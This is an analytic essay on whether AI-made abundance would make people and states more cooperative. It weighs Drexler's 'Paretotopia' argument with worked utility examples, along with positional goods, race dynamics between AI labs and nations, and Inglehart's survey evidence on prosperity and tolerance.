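# Will AI-driven abundance make people and institutions more cooperative?

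## The claim that abundance brings cooperation, and how to test it

In discussions of advanced AI, *abundance* means output per person many times today's, with AI and machines producing most of it. The *transition* is the period in which AI comes to do most of the work that people now do. Many of those who expect both also hope that once there is plenty for everyone, people will be more tolerant and states will have less to fight over. Those who believe this can treat today's quarrels over AI as a passing problem that growth will ease, while those who doubt it will want to settle who holds power before the wealth arrives. Nobody has lived through AI-made abundance, so there is no direct evidence either way. But economists, political scientists and psychologists have recorded how people and countries behaved after growing richer.

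Abundance in this sense would still leave some things scarce. *AI and the Economy* (2026) predicts very low marginal costs (the cost of one more unit) for information, design, analysis and prediction, while land, energy and human time stay limited. Demis Hassabis went further when Perrigo (2025) asked him what he meant by "radical abundance" in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military*. He said that if AI helps researchers master fusion, better batteries and superconductors, energy will cost almost nothing. Desalination would then be cheap enough to end water shortages, and people could split sea water into rocket fuel, which would make it possible to mine asteroids. He said building the equipment could take decades.

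### Who makes the claim

Hassabis draws a political conclusion from this. He told Perrigo that where resources are finite, life eventually becomes zero-sum, meaning that one side gains only what another loses, and he called this "a major source of conflict". He later said at Stanford, in a conversation that McDowell (2026) published in June, that if the technology goes right, people will live in a "non-zero sum world for the first time in humanity's existence". Perrigo had objected that land is finite and that somebody will still grow rich from the asteroids. Hassabis replied that he was speaking of resources, that people would probably still want power, and that politics would have to deal with that. This reply narrows his claim considerably, since a large share of human conflict is over power.

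*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025), a paper on what to do before AI speeds up research and industry, contains the fullest current argument that abundance brings cooperation. MacAskill and Moorhouse write that shared abundance "could strongly encourage cooperation". In their example, the United States and China are each tempted to sabotage the other for a larger share of the world's resources. If fighting over shares endangers enormous future wealth, a state may expect to gain more by securing a modest share than by trying to win everything. The argument depends on that danger, because if the winner of a race would get the wealth anyway, greater abundance only makes winning more valuable. MacAskill and Moorhouse themselves add the condition that decision-makers would have to know what was coming.

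Their second argument concerns wealth that people already have. They say rising incomes seem to make societies spend more on safety, go to war less and become democratic more often. They attribute the caution to how people value money. Most people are risk-averse enough to refuse a coin toss that would either double or halve their wealth, and as they get richer they pay an ever higher premium to avoid catastrophe and become much more willing to pay for a longer life.

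The two arguments need different evidence, because the first is about how leaders respond to a forecast of wealth and the second is about how people change once they live with it. There is a great deal of historical evidence on the second but almost none on the first, since no government has ever had to decide whether to hold back from a rival because of a promised explosion in output. Timing matters too, because states and companies will make many of the choices about racing before the new wealth has had time to change anyone's habits. MacAskill and Moorhouse themselves list forces that work against cooperation in the meantime. Countries that take shortcuts on safety may grow faster than careful ones, and whoever grabs newly valuable resources first gains an advantage.

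Some people extend the claim from resources to values. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study that breaks opinions about AI risk into chains of reasoning, records one speaker's argument that superintelligence speeds up material progress, which creates radical abundance, which in turn relaxes or removes the trade-offs that scarcity forces between value systems. The argument works for some disputes, such as whether a city should build a hospital or a concert hall, because a city with enough money can build both. But more money wouldn't resolve a disagreement about whether abortion should be legal, because neither side lacks anything money can buy.

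*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) offers a more guarded version of the claim, applied to international relations. It says that economic growth might promote peace by "easing tensions and encouraging liberalization", and that scarcity "might largely disappear as a source of conflict". It also explains why the same technology could be "profoundly destabilizing". Rivals would be unsure who was stronger and afraid of soon being overtaken, and scholars since Thucydides have counted uneven growth between states among the causes of war. The paper cites MacAskill and Moorhouse and the technologist Eric Drexler for the hopeful view, but also cites a forthcoming paper by the philosopher Jens Jørund Tyssedal, who denies that AI can end scarcity. Tyssedal's University of Bergen profile says he studies goods whose supply is hard or impossible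 to increase, such as pristine nature, urban housing, attractive jobs and high status. Some of these are *positional goods*, which people value for being more or better than what others have, so growth cannot supply them to everyone.

Some AI executives describe a future of abundance without promising harmony. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) imagines flourishing on a scale that is hard to picture today, but says it "is not guaranteed" and then discusses who will hold power. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, wrote in *The Future is for Everyone* in August 2026 that past advances left more people sharing greater prosperity, health and freedom, and that the coming abundance "can be shared by everyone". Yet he relies on people with opposed interests checking one another to keep that future safe, so his plan does not assume that people will become much nicer.

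### Four claims that often travel together

These statements run together at least four different propositions:

1. Richer people are kinder or more tolerant.
2. Richer people have less reason to fight.
3. Richer countries govern themselves more cooperatively.
4. Richer states treat each other better.

Each of the four claims can be true while the others are false. A young man who leaves an armed band because a farm now pays better has less reason to fight, but his character may not have changed. A country can hold fair elections and still bomb its neighbour. Hassabis's remarks about finite resources concern reasons to fight, among both citizens and states. MacAskill and Moorhouse's pie concerns how states treat each other, and in their remarks on income they also make the claim about government. Evidence for one claim is therefore weak support for the others, though writers on AI often move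 from one to another within a paragraph.

All of them involve *cooperation*, which means accepting a loss, or passing up a gain that would harm others, so that a group does better. Institutions can cooperate as well as people. A taxpayer who declares all her income cooperates, and so does a government that leaves office after losing an election it could have rigged. Cooperation is hardest in a *social dilemma*, where each party does best by not cooperating, but all do better if all cooperate than if none do. Hassabis said at Stanford that the AI companies are in a prisoners' dilemma, the best-known social dilemma: a company that takes more time to make a system safe falls behind one that just releases it. The table illustrates this with invented numbers. The first number in each cell is what Lab A gets, and the second is what Lab B gets.

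| | Lab B takes time for safety | Lab B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab A takes time for safety** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Lab A rushes** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B waits, A gets 4 by rushing and 3 by waiting. If B rushes, A gets 1 by rushing and 0 by waiting. So A rushes whatever B does, B reasons the same way, and they get 1 each when they could have had 3 each by waiting.

If AI makes every payoff in the table ten times as large, A still does better by rushing. It gets 40 instead of 30 against a careful rival, and 10 instead of 0 against a reckless one. This holds even if extra money matters less to the rich, because rushing still brings some gain and nothing offsets it. Waiting becomes the better choice only if something does, such as a fine, a bad conscience or the fear of a disaster that would hit both labs. Suppose such a deterrent takes 2 off the payoff from rushing. In the original table, A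 then gets 2 by rushing and 3 by waiting against a careful rival, and −1 by rushing and 0 by waiting against a reckless one, so waiting is better in both cases. In the tenfold table the same deterrent is too small, because against a careful rival A still gets 38 by rushing and only 30 by waiting.

Abundance therefore has two opposing effects on cooperation. It increases what a defector can take, but it also makes each additional unit matter less, so fear or conscience can more easily outweigh the temptation to defect. Which effect is stronger depends on the people and the prize, and can't be worked out by arithmetic alone.

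The outcomes that researchers measure also differ more than everyday speech suggests. Tolerance is an attitude, which surveys measure with questions such as whom a person would accept as a neighbour, and a tolerant person may not have to give up anything. Generosity means giving up money or time. A man can be at ease with his neighbour's religion and still be unwilling to pay for his neighbour's hospital. Peace is an absence of organised violence, and it can result from fear as well as goodwill. Two states that would each lose a war may keep the peace for decades while they detest each other. Democracy is a set of rules about who governs and how they can lose office, and it may survive among citizens who trust each other very little. Generosity fits the definition of cooperation most closely. The other three fit it only when somebody gives up something they could have had, as when a majority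 that could strip a minority of its rights chooses not to, or an army that could win a war does not attack.

### Four questions for every case

Past cases of enrichment differ from one another and from anything AI may bring, so we should ask the same four questions about each. Does cooperation depend on the level of wealth or on its growth? Does wealth cause the change in cooperation or only accompany it? Who receives the wealth? Does producing it require many people's work?

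Two imaginary countries, one rich and stagnant, the other poor and growing fast, show the difference between the level of wealth and its growth. If being well off makes people cooperative, the rich country should be more cooperative, and the benefit should last after growth stops. If what helps is the sense that everyone can gain without taking from others, the growing country should be more cooperative, but this may not last through a long slump. AI could bring very fast growth followed by a plateau. Cooperation should then last through the plateau if it depends on wealth, but may fade if it depends on growth. Growth can also cause fear between rival states when one grows much faster than the other, even though both are getting richer.

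It is harder to show that wealth causes cooperation. Rich countries tend to have more schooling, older populations and stronger courts, any of which might produce tolerance or peace regardless of income. Causation can also run the other way, since peace makes it easier for a country to grow rich. Researchers get closer to an answer when people gain wealth for reasons unrelated to their behaviour, such as a lottery win or a change in a world price. These studies usually involve modest sums and short periods, so the strongest causal evidence tends to come from conditions least like abundance. Long-term comparisons between countries cover larger changes in wealth but leave more room for other explanations.

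Average output per person doesn't show how income is distributed. Suppose output rises tenfold in a country of a hundred people, and one person receives the whole increase. Output per person is ten times higher, but the other ninety-nine people live as they did before, and the one who gained can now afford to buy the country's newspapers. If wealth makes people cooperative by making them secure, this growth has made only one person more secure.

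AI wealth may be concentrated in a few hands. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, pointed out in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* that John D. Rockefeller's fortune came to about 2 percent of American output in the Gilded Age. The same share today would be some $600 billion, and Elon Musk already had about $700 billion when Amodei wrote. Amodei thinks AI could push personal fortunes well into the trillions. Kalash, in *The Abundance Paradox*, an essay for the Canadian think tank CIGI, argues that once production no longer depends on labour, distribution becomes a political choice. Governments might pay citizens out of taxes on computing power or AI profits, or the firms that own the systems might pay stipends themselves, in which case belonging to a platform would matter more than citizenship. He expects a similar split between countries, with the few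 that have chips, data and talent holding leverage over the rest, as oil producers did in the twentieth century.

When production needs many people's work, workers have leverage because they can refuse to do it. Amodei writes that democracy ultimately depends on the economy's need for the population as a whole, and that without this leverage its "implicit social contract" may stop working. Earlier machines did not remove the leverage. Some 250 years ago, 90 percent of Americans lived on farms; when machines took over farm work, people moved to factories and later to offices, and wages rose with output. Amodei doubts that this will happen again, because AI is coming to match human abilities in general and so would also be good at the new jobs. Perrigo told Hassabis that citizens won democracy largely because they could withhold their labour and threaten to overthrow the state. Hassabis answered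 "Maybe," and suggested that something better than democracy might have to evolve. Drago and Laine call the danger the *intelligence curse*, meaning that powerful actors lose their incentive to invest in people once AI replaces those people's labour.

Zuckerberg, by contrast, expects employment to grow over time. He argues that computing power will always be finite, so it will make more sense to use it for valuable inventions than to automate existing jobs. If he is right, AI wealth will resemble industrial wealth in needing people's work, and the record of industrial countries will be a better guide to its effects. Places that grew rich without needing their people's work are closer precedents if Amodei is right.

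All the evidence comes from increases in resources far smaller than the thousandfold increase Drexler's argument supposes. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that technological progress raised average incomes by about 1 percent a year over the last century, or roughly 2.7 times in total. At that pace, a thousandfold increase would take nearly seven hundred years. Amodei considers a scenario in which output grows by 10 to 20 percent a year, and even at those rates a thousandfold increase would take about 38 to 73 years. A thousandfold increase is about ten doublings, and a pattern that holds over the first two or three may flatten or reverse before the tenth.

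## Drexler's argument from a thousandfold increase in resources

The thousandfold figure comes from Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology. In *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, a 2018 talk at an effective altruism conference in London, he argued that leaders who expect AI to multiply the world's resources by a thousand will have much less reason to fight over them. He made the argument again in a 2024 article with the same title.

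Drexler accepts that dividing resources is a zero-sum game however many there are, but he thinks the parties will care less about the size of their shares as resources grow. His argument requires them to expect that growth, but not to become kinder.

### Three sizes of pie

Suppose A and B, who could be people, companies or countries, each hold half a unit of resources. If the total is fixed, A can get to 0.9 only by reducing B's share to 0.1.

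If the total grows by half, to 1.5 units, both can gain. Drexler calls an outcome *Pareto-preferred* when at least one party is better off and no one is worse off. Here, that means any division that gives each party at least its original half unit, so A's share can be anything from one third to two thirds. If A takes 90 percent, B gets 0.15 units, less than a third of what it started with, and has a strong reason to resist.

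On a pie of 1,000 units, a party that started with 0.5 units needs only 0.05 percent of the total to keep what it had, so almost any division is Pareto-preferred. If A takes 90 percent, B still gets 100 units, 200 times B's starting amount. Drexler calls the region in which everybody gains enormously "Paretotopia".

People usually get less out of an extra dollar the more dollars they have, which economists call diminishing marginal utility. Counting units therefore doesn't show how much the parties care about them. Drexler represents diminishing marginal utility with *logarithmic utility*, in which the value of holding Q units is ln(Q), the natural logarithm of Q. A doubling is then always worth 0.69, whether from $100,000 to $200,000 or from $100 million to $200 million. The table applies this rule to the three pies. Each figure is the change in utility from the half unit each party began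 with, except in the last column, which compares A's two outcomes.

| Total resources | Even split: each party | 90–10 split: A | 90–10 split: B | What A adds by taking 90% instead of 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | +0.59 | −1.61 | 0.59 |
| 1.5 | +0.41 | +0.99 | −1.20 | 0.59 |
| 1,000 | +6.91 | +7.50 | +5.30 | 0.59 |

The last column is always 0.59 because going from 50 to 90 percent multiplies A's holdings by 1.8 whatever the total is, and ln(1.8) is 0.59. But A's gain from an even split grows with the size of the pie. On the 1.5-unit pie, the extra 0.59 is more than A's whole gain from an even split. On the thousand-unit pie, A gains 6.91 by agreeing to split evenly, and taking 90 percent instead adds only about a twelfth to that.

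Drexler also said in the talk that "greed brings risk," because a party that tries to take nearly everything will meet resistance that a party asking for a fair share will not. He thinks each party has so little to gain from greed, and so much to lose, that it does best to aim for a division the others will see as reasonably fair.

### How sure of winning a party would have to be

It is true that 0.59 is small next to 6.91, but this comparison doesn't settle whether A should fight. A has to weigh what it could win against what it could lose, and both depend on what happens to the loser. Suppose A can either accept an even split or fight, and that the winner of a fight gets 90 percent and the loser 10 percent. Writing u for utility, A does better by fighting if its chance of winning is above

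p* = [u(even split) − u(losing)] / [u(winning) − u(losing)].

With logarithmic utility, p* on the fixed pie is ln(0.5/0.1) divided by ln(0.9/0.1), or 1.61/2.20, which is 73 percent. On the thousandfold pie, it is ln(500/100) divided by ln(900/100), which is also 73 percent. The extra wealth doesn't make A any more reluctant to fight, because p* depends only on the ratios between the payoffs from winning, losing and splitting, and those ratios are the same on both pies.

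Other utility functions give the same result if they have *constant relative risk aversion*, meaning that a person's attitude to gambling a given percentage of her wealth doesn't depend on how rich she is. If A values Q units at −1/Q, which makes it more cautious than the logarithm does, it needs a 90 percent chance of winning on either pie. If A values every unit equally, and so isn't cautious at all, it needs only a 50 percent chance, again on either pie.

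The answer changes if losing the fight would also wipe out A's gains from growth. Suppose the winner gets 900 units and the loser goes back to half a unit, because the fighting destroys the rest. Then p* is ln(1,000) divided by ln(1,800), or 6.91/7.50, so A needs a 92 percent chance of winning. The same arithmetic applies to a party that is certain to beat its rival but might wreck the economy in doing so. That party does better to share if fighting has more than an 8 percent chance of sending it back to where it started.

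If ordinary war damage instead destroys a fifth of all resources, A needs an 83 percent chance of winning rather than 73, but both figures are the same however large the total resources are. So with logarithmic utility, abundance restrains A only if losing would wipe out most of that abundance. A war that destroys chip factories and power grids before AI has transformed the economy could do this, but a struggle over a budget or control of an AI company hardly would, because the loser still gets part of a large total. MacAskill and Moorhouse built the same condition into their example of the United States and China.

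A party that is very likely to win won't accept half in any of these cases, but the risk of losing the growth makes it demand less. With a thousandfold increase in resources and a 95 percent chance of winning, A would settle for about 81 percent of the total if losing still left it a tenth, and for 62 percent if losing would put it back where it started.

All this assumes that the parties judge their chances correctly. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, a retrospective on two years of his articles, Drexler lists uncertainty among the pressures towards cooperation. Uncertainty does have that effect if it makes leaders doubt that they would win. But Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles, so two states could go to war with each believing it has a good chance of winning. Even if war is only worthwhile above a 92 percent chance of victory,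 a leader who wrongly believes his chance is 95 percent could still choose to fight.

### What Drexler's footnote concedes

Drexler knows that logarithmic utility doesn't capture the preferences he has in mind. A footnote to the written *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* imagines someone who has $100,000 a year to spend on herself. In one scenario, she either stays at that level or goes up to $200,000. In the other, she receives either $100 million or $200 million. Under logarithmic utility, the difference between the two outcomes matters equally in both scenarios, but Drexler writes that most people would be "far more motivated" to double what they have now than to double a life-changing windfall. He concludes that the value of an outcome depends on a person's circumstances when she evaluates it.

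Drexler has to assume something close to *satiation*, which means that a person's desire for more runs out. Suppose A has no use for more than 400 units. After the thousandfold increase, an even split gives A 500, so A has no reason to fight even if it is certain to win. Drexler lists satiable desires among the factors that support his argument, along with information goods, which one person can use without leaving less for anyone else. If most of what people want is of these two kinds, his conclusion follows, and the case for it gets stronger as resources grow.

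He adds that decision-makers must face "in effect a single-step decision" about the whole expansion. This is a demanding condition, because a thousandfold increase amounts to about 17 successive increases of 50 percent. If leaders reconsider at each step whether to grab or share, each decision looks like the middle row of the table, where the extra gain from grabbing is larger than the whole gain from sharing. At 3.5 percent a year, which Drexler gives as typical growth for the world economy, a single 50 percent increase takes about twelve years. To meet the condition, AI would have to speed up growth enough to fit the whole expansion into a single planning horizon.

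If people judge wealth relative to what they already have, their judgments will change as they grow richer. To someone living on $100,000 a year, $200 million may look hardly better than $100 million. After ten years on $100 million, she may well think of $200 million as twice as much. So a party that agreed to an even split in advance could want to renegotiate once it is rich, and a rival who foresees this has less reason to sign. Political scientists call this a *commitment problem*, in which a deal that would benefit both sides fails because one cannot trust the other to keep it.

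### Goods that growth cannot multiply

People who have all the food and gadgets they want may still want things that AI can't make more of. The economist Fred Hirsch called these positional goods in his 1976 book *Social Limits to Growth*. Tyssedal (2025), in *What is a positional good?*, shows that Hirsch meant all scarce goods whose supply nobody can expand much, at least in the short or medium term, without making them worse, and not only goods that people value by comparison with what others have. Tyssedal suggests calling this wider category fixed-supply goods to avoid confusion.

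Some of these goods, such as beautiful landscapes and paintings by the old masters, are naturally scarce. In other cases the limit is social. A status symbol stops conferring status once everybody has it, and an "undiscovered" holiday spot loses its appeal once too many people go there. People can end up competing for such goods without being vain or envious. A family may want a house on the coast only because they like to swim, but they still have to outbid other families who want one too.

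This is a problem for Drexler's argument, because the outcome of an auction depends on relative wealth. If A and B both want the only house on a bay and will pay whatever it takes, A will get it with 0.9 units of wealth to B's 0.1. A will also get it with 900 units to B's 100, but the price could be up to a thousand times higher. When people compete for something in fixed supply, the difference between holding 50 percent and 90 percent of the wealth matters as much after a thousandfold increase in resources as before it.

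Hirsch went further and predicted that growth would make conflict over distribution worse. As Tyssedal reconstructs the argument, growth first satisfies most people's need for food, clothing and shelter, and while everybody is gaining they don't argue much about who gains most. Then they want suburban homes, leisure land and leading positions. These run out, and the struggle over shares returns, threatening in Hirsch's words to "displace Smithian harmony by Hobbesian strife". Much of the struggle is also wasted effort. If ten people compete for three attractive jobs and all spend two more years at university, three still get the jobs and all ten have lost two years.

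*Fred Hirsch's Social Limits to Growth* (2016) argues that Hirsch stretched his category of positional goods too far. Harvard and Yale have a limited number of seats, but the number of college degrees isn't fixed. Tyssedal largely agrees about education. He thinks many rich countries can now expand it without making it much less valuable, so he counts only elite education as a positional good. He also corrects Hirsch's claim that competition for positional goods is zero-sum. If builders can add a few houses to a pleasant suburb without spoiling it, a family can move in without another moving out.

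Economists who write about AI expect some of what Hirsch described. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) predicts that land will probably rise in value as the economy grows and other things become easier to reproduce. It also predicts that people will still care whether something is an original, partly because owning one is a status symbol. In the theoretical model in *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* (2026), owners of scarce assets collect higher rents only if automation still frees real resources after people have responded to lower prices by buying more. Access to the scarce things then depends on people's incomes, who already owns the assets, and how far the people with high incomes are also the owners.

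Tyssedal applies Hirsch's ideas to AI in *The Mirage of Abundance*, the paper that Rendall and colleagues cite against the hopeful view. In the abstract on PhilPeople, Tyssedal says the idea that AI will create abundance and thereby help to secure social harmony is false, "just like all other visions of abundance have been". The question matters to Tyssedal because, if conflicts of interest persist in a society with powerful AI, so do incentives to misuse it.

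He is surely right that scarcity won't end, but Drexler's argument requires only that the things that stay scarce be less worth fighting a war over than the things that become plentiful. This seems plausible for seaside houses and old master paintings, since people normally compete for them with money, and someone who loses an auction doesn't starve. Territory and high office are harder cases, because people have often killed for them.

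### How much people care about rank

Some researchers have tried to measure the desire to be ahead of others by asking people to choose between imaginary worlds. Harvard Magazine reported on a survey in which Solnick and Hemenway put twelve such questions to 257 staff, faculty members and students at the Harvard School of Public Health. In one world, a person has more of something than others do. In the other, she has more than in the first world but less than everyone else. For example, she might earn $50,000 while others earn $25,000, or $100,000 while others earn $200,000. When the question was about income, 48 percent turned down the world in which everyone, themselves included, was richer.

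If those answers are sincere, nearly half the respondents would reject an outcome that is Pareto-preferred when measured in money. Later surveys show that how much people care about relative position depends on the good. According to *Mea Culpa*, a blog post that collects several of these surveys, Carlsson, Johansson-Stenman and Martinsson found in a random sample of Swedes that people cared a lot about how their income and cars compared with other people's, but much less about how their leisure and car safety did. Alpizar, Carlsson and Johansson-Stenman found that relative position mattered more for houses and cars than for holidays and insurance, though it mattered considerably for those too. This is mildly encouraging, since it suggests that people can enjoy free time and safety without needing more of them than their neighbours have.

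The surveys are weak evidence of what people would do. *Is relative income of overriding importance for individuals?* argues that the answers change with the structure of the survey and with how much respondents know, and that people's actual choices show they care about real income. Respondents also lose nothing by turning down an imaginary raise. The Harvard respondents were choosing whether to double an income, so we can't infer from their answers whether they would give up a thousandfold increase to stay ahead.

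Drexler answers the worry about rank by saying that people could keep the ranks they have. In his talk, AI ends poverty while billionaires "remain on top, and build starships" and the world's poor stay at the bottom but own orbital spacecraft. Respondents to the Harvard question, by contrast, could get richer only by falling below everyone else. Keeping the ranks should reassure a billionaire who fears that he will lose his place by sharing. It offers less to people who want to rise, because they can do so only if someone else falls. In the article, Drexler claims only that a vast increase in resources can reduce the problem "to some degree".

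### Power, security and wants without limit

Power over other people is an even harder case for Drexler's argument, and he writes that the value people place on it "remains problematic". Two people can't both give the orders, even if they both own starships. If A wants B to obey, making B rich doesn't satisfy A, and it may make B harder to control.

Power also matters to people who have no wish to dominate anyone. Drexler said in the talk that we object to others having a lot of resources and security because they tend to use them at our expense. A 90–10 split gives A nine times as much as B to spend on weapons, however large the total, so B has good reason to care about shares even if it wants nothing more for itself. Drexler hopes that advanced AI will make it possible to build systems that can defend but not attack. These would offer a way out of the *security dilemma*, in which each side's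 defences look to the other like preparations for an attack and both sides keep arming. He believes such defences could work even between very unequal parties, though he also writes that the question needs further investigation. If B can't feel safe with a tenth of the total, it will still have reason to care about shares, however comfortably it lives.

Drexler told his audience that in a future of great abundance, policies that lead to fighting over resources in the South China Sea will "just look absurd". This is convincing for fish and gas, but the sea is also a route for warships and a matter of national pride, and AI doesn't make more of either. In his article, Drexler concedes something similar about war in general. He traces war to tribes competing for land, but says that religion, ethnicity, grievance and fear have since become causes in their own right, and that the effects of competition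 for resources would persist even if the competition ended.

Some people and organisations also have aims that no amount of wealth would satisfy. A movement that wants to convert as many people as possible, or to settle as many planets as possible, can always use more. Its utility is roughly proportional to its resources, so if total resources grow a thousandfold, increasing its share from 50 to 90 percent is worth a thousand times as much as before. If the loser of a fight keeps a tenth, such a movement would prefer to fight whenever its chance of winning is above 50 percent. Even if losing would return it to where it started, the threshold rises only to about 56 percent. One such party may be enough to spoil the arrangement for others who would be content with their shares.

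### Whether rich factions would still want to seize power

The same disagreement comes up in online debates about whether democracy can survive once governments no longer need workers or soldiers. Some people argue that a coup becomes less attractive when there is enough to make everyone fairly rich, because a general who already has nearly everything he wants for himself would risk prison or death for very little. They usually limit this claim to countries that are already rich and democratic, and their main example is Norway, which stayed democratic when it began earning a lot of money from oil. Norway is weak evidence for a general rule, because it is only one country and oil income has never come close to dominating its economy.

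Others expect the few who control AI to look after everyone else out of ordinary generosity, since it would cost them so little. Diminishing marginal utility gives this some support. With logarithmic utility, giving away 1 percent of one's wealth always lowers utility by about 0.01, but after a thousandfold increase in wealth, that 1 percent pays for a thousand times as much. Critics reply that people find reasons to stop being generous when nobody can make them continue, and that a few ruthless members of the group would be enough to push the generous ones aside.

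The most serious objection is that factions often seize power because they fear what their rivals would do with it. A party that expects its enemies to jail its members won't be reassured by the size of the economy. The formula for p* can include this fear. Let r be the faction's estimate of the chance that, if it waits, a rival will strike first and win. Waiting then no longer guarantees the even split, and the minimum chance of victory that justifies a coup falls from p* to (1 − r) × p*. If r is 50 percent, a threshold of 73 percent falls to 37 percent. Even where the faction would lose all the gains from growth if defeated, the threshold falls from 92 percent to 46 percent. If the rival reasons in the same way, both have reason to strike first, although each would have been content with half.

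## Post-war generations: growing up secure and becoming more tolerant

Drexler takes people's wants as given and asks what they would do with far more resources. The political scientist Ronald Inglehart, who founded the World Values Survey, argued that prosperity changes what people want. People who grew up in Western Europe and North America after the Second World War had more money, more peace and better welfare states than any generation before them. He found that they put less weight on economic security and public order than their elders, and were more accepting of foreigners, homosexuality and divorce. More recently, parties hostile to immigrants have won large shares of the vote in the same countries, although their economies kept growing.

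### Inglehart's theory

Inglehart (2007), in *Postmaterialist Values and the Shift from Survival to Self-Expression Values*, builds the theory on two hypotheses. One is the *scarcity hypothesis*, which holds that people give priority to whatever they need most urgently. Someone who might go hungry puts food and safety first, and someone who has both starts to care more about belonging, esteem and self-expression. Inglehart compares this to diminishing marginal utility, which Drexler also relies on.

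According to the *socialization hypothesis*, people form their basic values before adulthood and change them little afterwards. A country that gets rich quickly would therefore keep most of its old values at first, and these would change as people who grew up in prosperity replaced people who hadn't.

The key factor in the theory is *existential security*, the sense that one can take survival for granted, and income is only a rough guide to it. Inglehart didn't expect to find many post-materialists in Kuwait because income there was unequal and government ineffective, so many Kuwaitis had not grown up feeling secure. AI-made wealth might also fail to make people feel secure, since a country could become enormously rich while most of its people depended on payments that somebody else could stop.

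To measure values, interviewers ask people which goals their country should put first. The short version offers four: maintaining order, fighting rising prices, giving people more say in government decisions, and protecting free speech. Respondents must pick two, because almost everybody likes all four. Those who pick the first two are classed as materialists, those who pick the last two as post-materialists, and the rest as mixed. Holding *post-materialist values* means putting self-expression and autonomy ahead of economic and physical security. Inglehart says post-materialists consume more than materialists and like high incomes as much as anyone, but give income a lower priority.

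When he first asked these questions in six West European countries around 1970, materialists outnumbered post-materialists by more than twelve to one among people aged 65 and over. But among those aged 18 to 25, post-materialists were the larger group.

### Whether the young changed as they aged

A gap between old and young in a single year could be either a *life-cycle effect* or a *cohort effect*. In a life-cycle effect, people become more materialist as they take on mortgages and children. Society as a whole stays the same, because each generation ends up as materialist as its parents. A cohort effect is a lasting difference between people born at different times, so society changes as the older generations die.

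To tell these apart, researchers have to follow each generation for decades. Surveys in Britain, France, West Germany, Italy, Belgium and the Netherlands repeated the questions almost every year from 1970, and by 2008 several hundred thousand people had answered them. For each generation, Inglehart and his colleagues subtracted the percentage of materialists from the percentage of post-materialists and plotted the difference over time. If people grew more materialist with age, each generation's line would slope downwards. The lines fluctuated but stayed roughly level in the long run. People who were 20 in 1970 were about as post-materialist at 50 as they had been when young.

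The ups and downs were *period effects*, changes that current conditions cause in all generations at once. Every generation became more materialist during the economic troubles of the 1970s and less so when the economy recovered, while the gap between generations hardly changed. As the older generations died, the population as a whole became more post-materialist. In the United States, where surveys began a little later, there were about three materialists for every post-materialist at first, but by around 2000 there were two and a half post-materialists for every materialist.

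This is good evidence of a lasting difference between generations. It is weaker evidence that security caused it, because people born after the war also had much more schooling than their parents and were more likely to live in cities. Inglehart found that young and old held similar values in poor countries that had seen little growth for fifty years, so being young isn't enough by itself to explain the difference. But those countries had also expanded their universities less. The short-term movements are also hard to interpret because they follow inflation closely. One of the two materialist goals is fighting rising prices, so a person may choose it in an inflationary year without having changed in any deeper way.

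The connection with tolerance is strong. *Trump and the Populist Authoritarian Parties*, a 2017 article by Inglehart and the political scientist Pippa Norris, draws on his earlier surveys. It reports that across the United States, Britain, France, West Germany and Sweden, 70 percent of pure materialists wanted employers to prefer natives over immigrants when jobs are scarce, compared with 25 percent of pure post-materialists. Materialists were also six times as likely to say they wouldn't want foreigners as neighbours.

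Inglehart and Norris explain this by what they call an authoritarian reflex. If a tribe's land produces just enough food to feed it and another tribe moves in, one of them may not survive, so hostility to outsiders is realistic. People under threat unite behind a strong leader and insist that everyone conform, while people who feel safe can be open. But the two groups also had different stakes in the question about jobs. Post-materialists tend to be better educated and more secure, and a lawyer, for example, seldom risks her own job by opposing preference for natives.

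### How far the pattern holds outside the West

Between 1981 and 2022, the World Values Survey collected answers from 406,185 people in 76 countries that took part more than once. The countries' average answers moved further apart on 27 of 40 questions asked throughout. If prosperity made people everywhere more tolerant, countries should have become more alike as the poorer ones grew richer. They diverged most on *emancipative values*, which put the freedom of the individual above obedience to the group. The spread between countries on whether homosexuality is justifiable more than doubled. In Australia, the share who thought obedience an important quality in a child fell from 39 to 18 percent, while in Pakistan it rose from 32 to 49 percent.

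Income still matters in these data, as rich countries tended to hold values similar to one another's in every period. Richer countries also tended to be further from the world's typical answers, but this was clear only in Europe. In Asia and Africa, the relationship was weaker and too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Places with similar incomes can also differ widely. Canada and Hong Kong both had an output per person of about $25,000 in 2000 and about $50,000 in 2020. On a scale from 0 to 1, acceptance of homosexuality rose from 0.49 to 0.74 in Canada and from 0.29 to 0.44 in Hong Kong.

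Hong Kong did become more tolerant, so the case doesn't refute Inglehart. But something other than income determined how tolerant it was at first and how fast that changed. Religion and region are plausible explanations, since neighbouring countries and countries with similar religions have become more alike in their values. Inglehart's theory may still turn out to be right about East Asia, which got rich later and whose secure generations are still young. So far, though, the evidence that wealth leads to tolerance comes mostly from the West, and AI would bring wealth to places where the connection is much less certain.

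### Growth without security

Inglehart and Norris divide the decades since the war in the rich democracies into two periods of about 35 years. In the first, nearly everyone benefited from economic growth, and Green parties and tolerance spread. In the second, economies kept growing, but almost all the gains went to the richest people. The richest 1 percent of Americans received less than 10 percent of national income from the 1930s to the 1970s, and 24 percent by 2007. The heads of the largest American companies earned 20 times as much as the average worker in 1965 and 354 times as much in 2012. Over the same decades, anti-immigrant parties grew from fringe parties into contenders for government.

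They explain separately why people vote for these parties and why more people do so now than thirty years ago. Those who vote for them do so mainly because they dislike cultural change and immigration, and income and unemployment are surprisingly poor predictors of who those voters are. But the parties' vote has grown because life has become less secure. Both explanations can be true. If older, more traditional people are always likelier to vote for such a party, and insecurity makes everybody somewhat likelier to, then a survey in any one year will show mainly the difference between traditional people and others, even though insecurity caused the growth in the vote.

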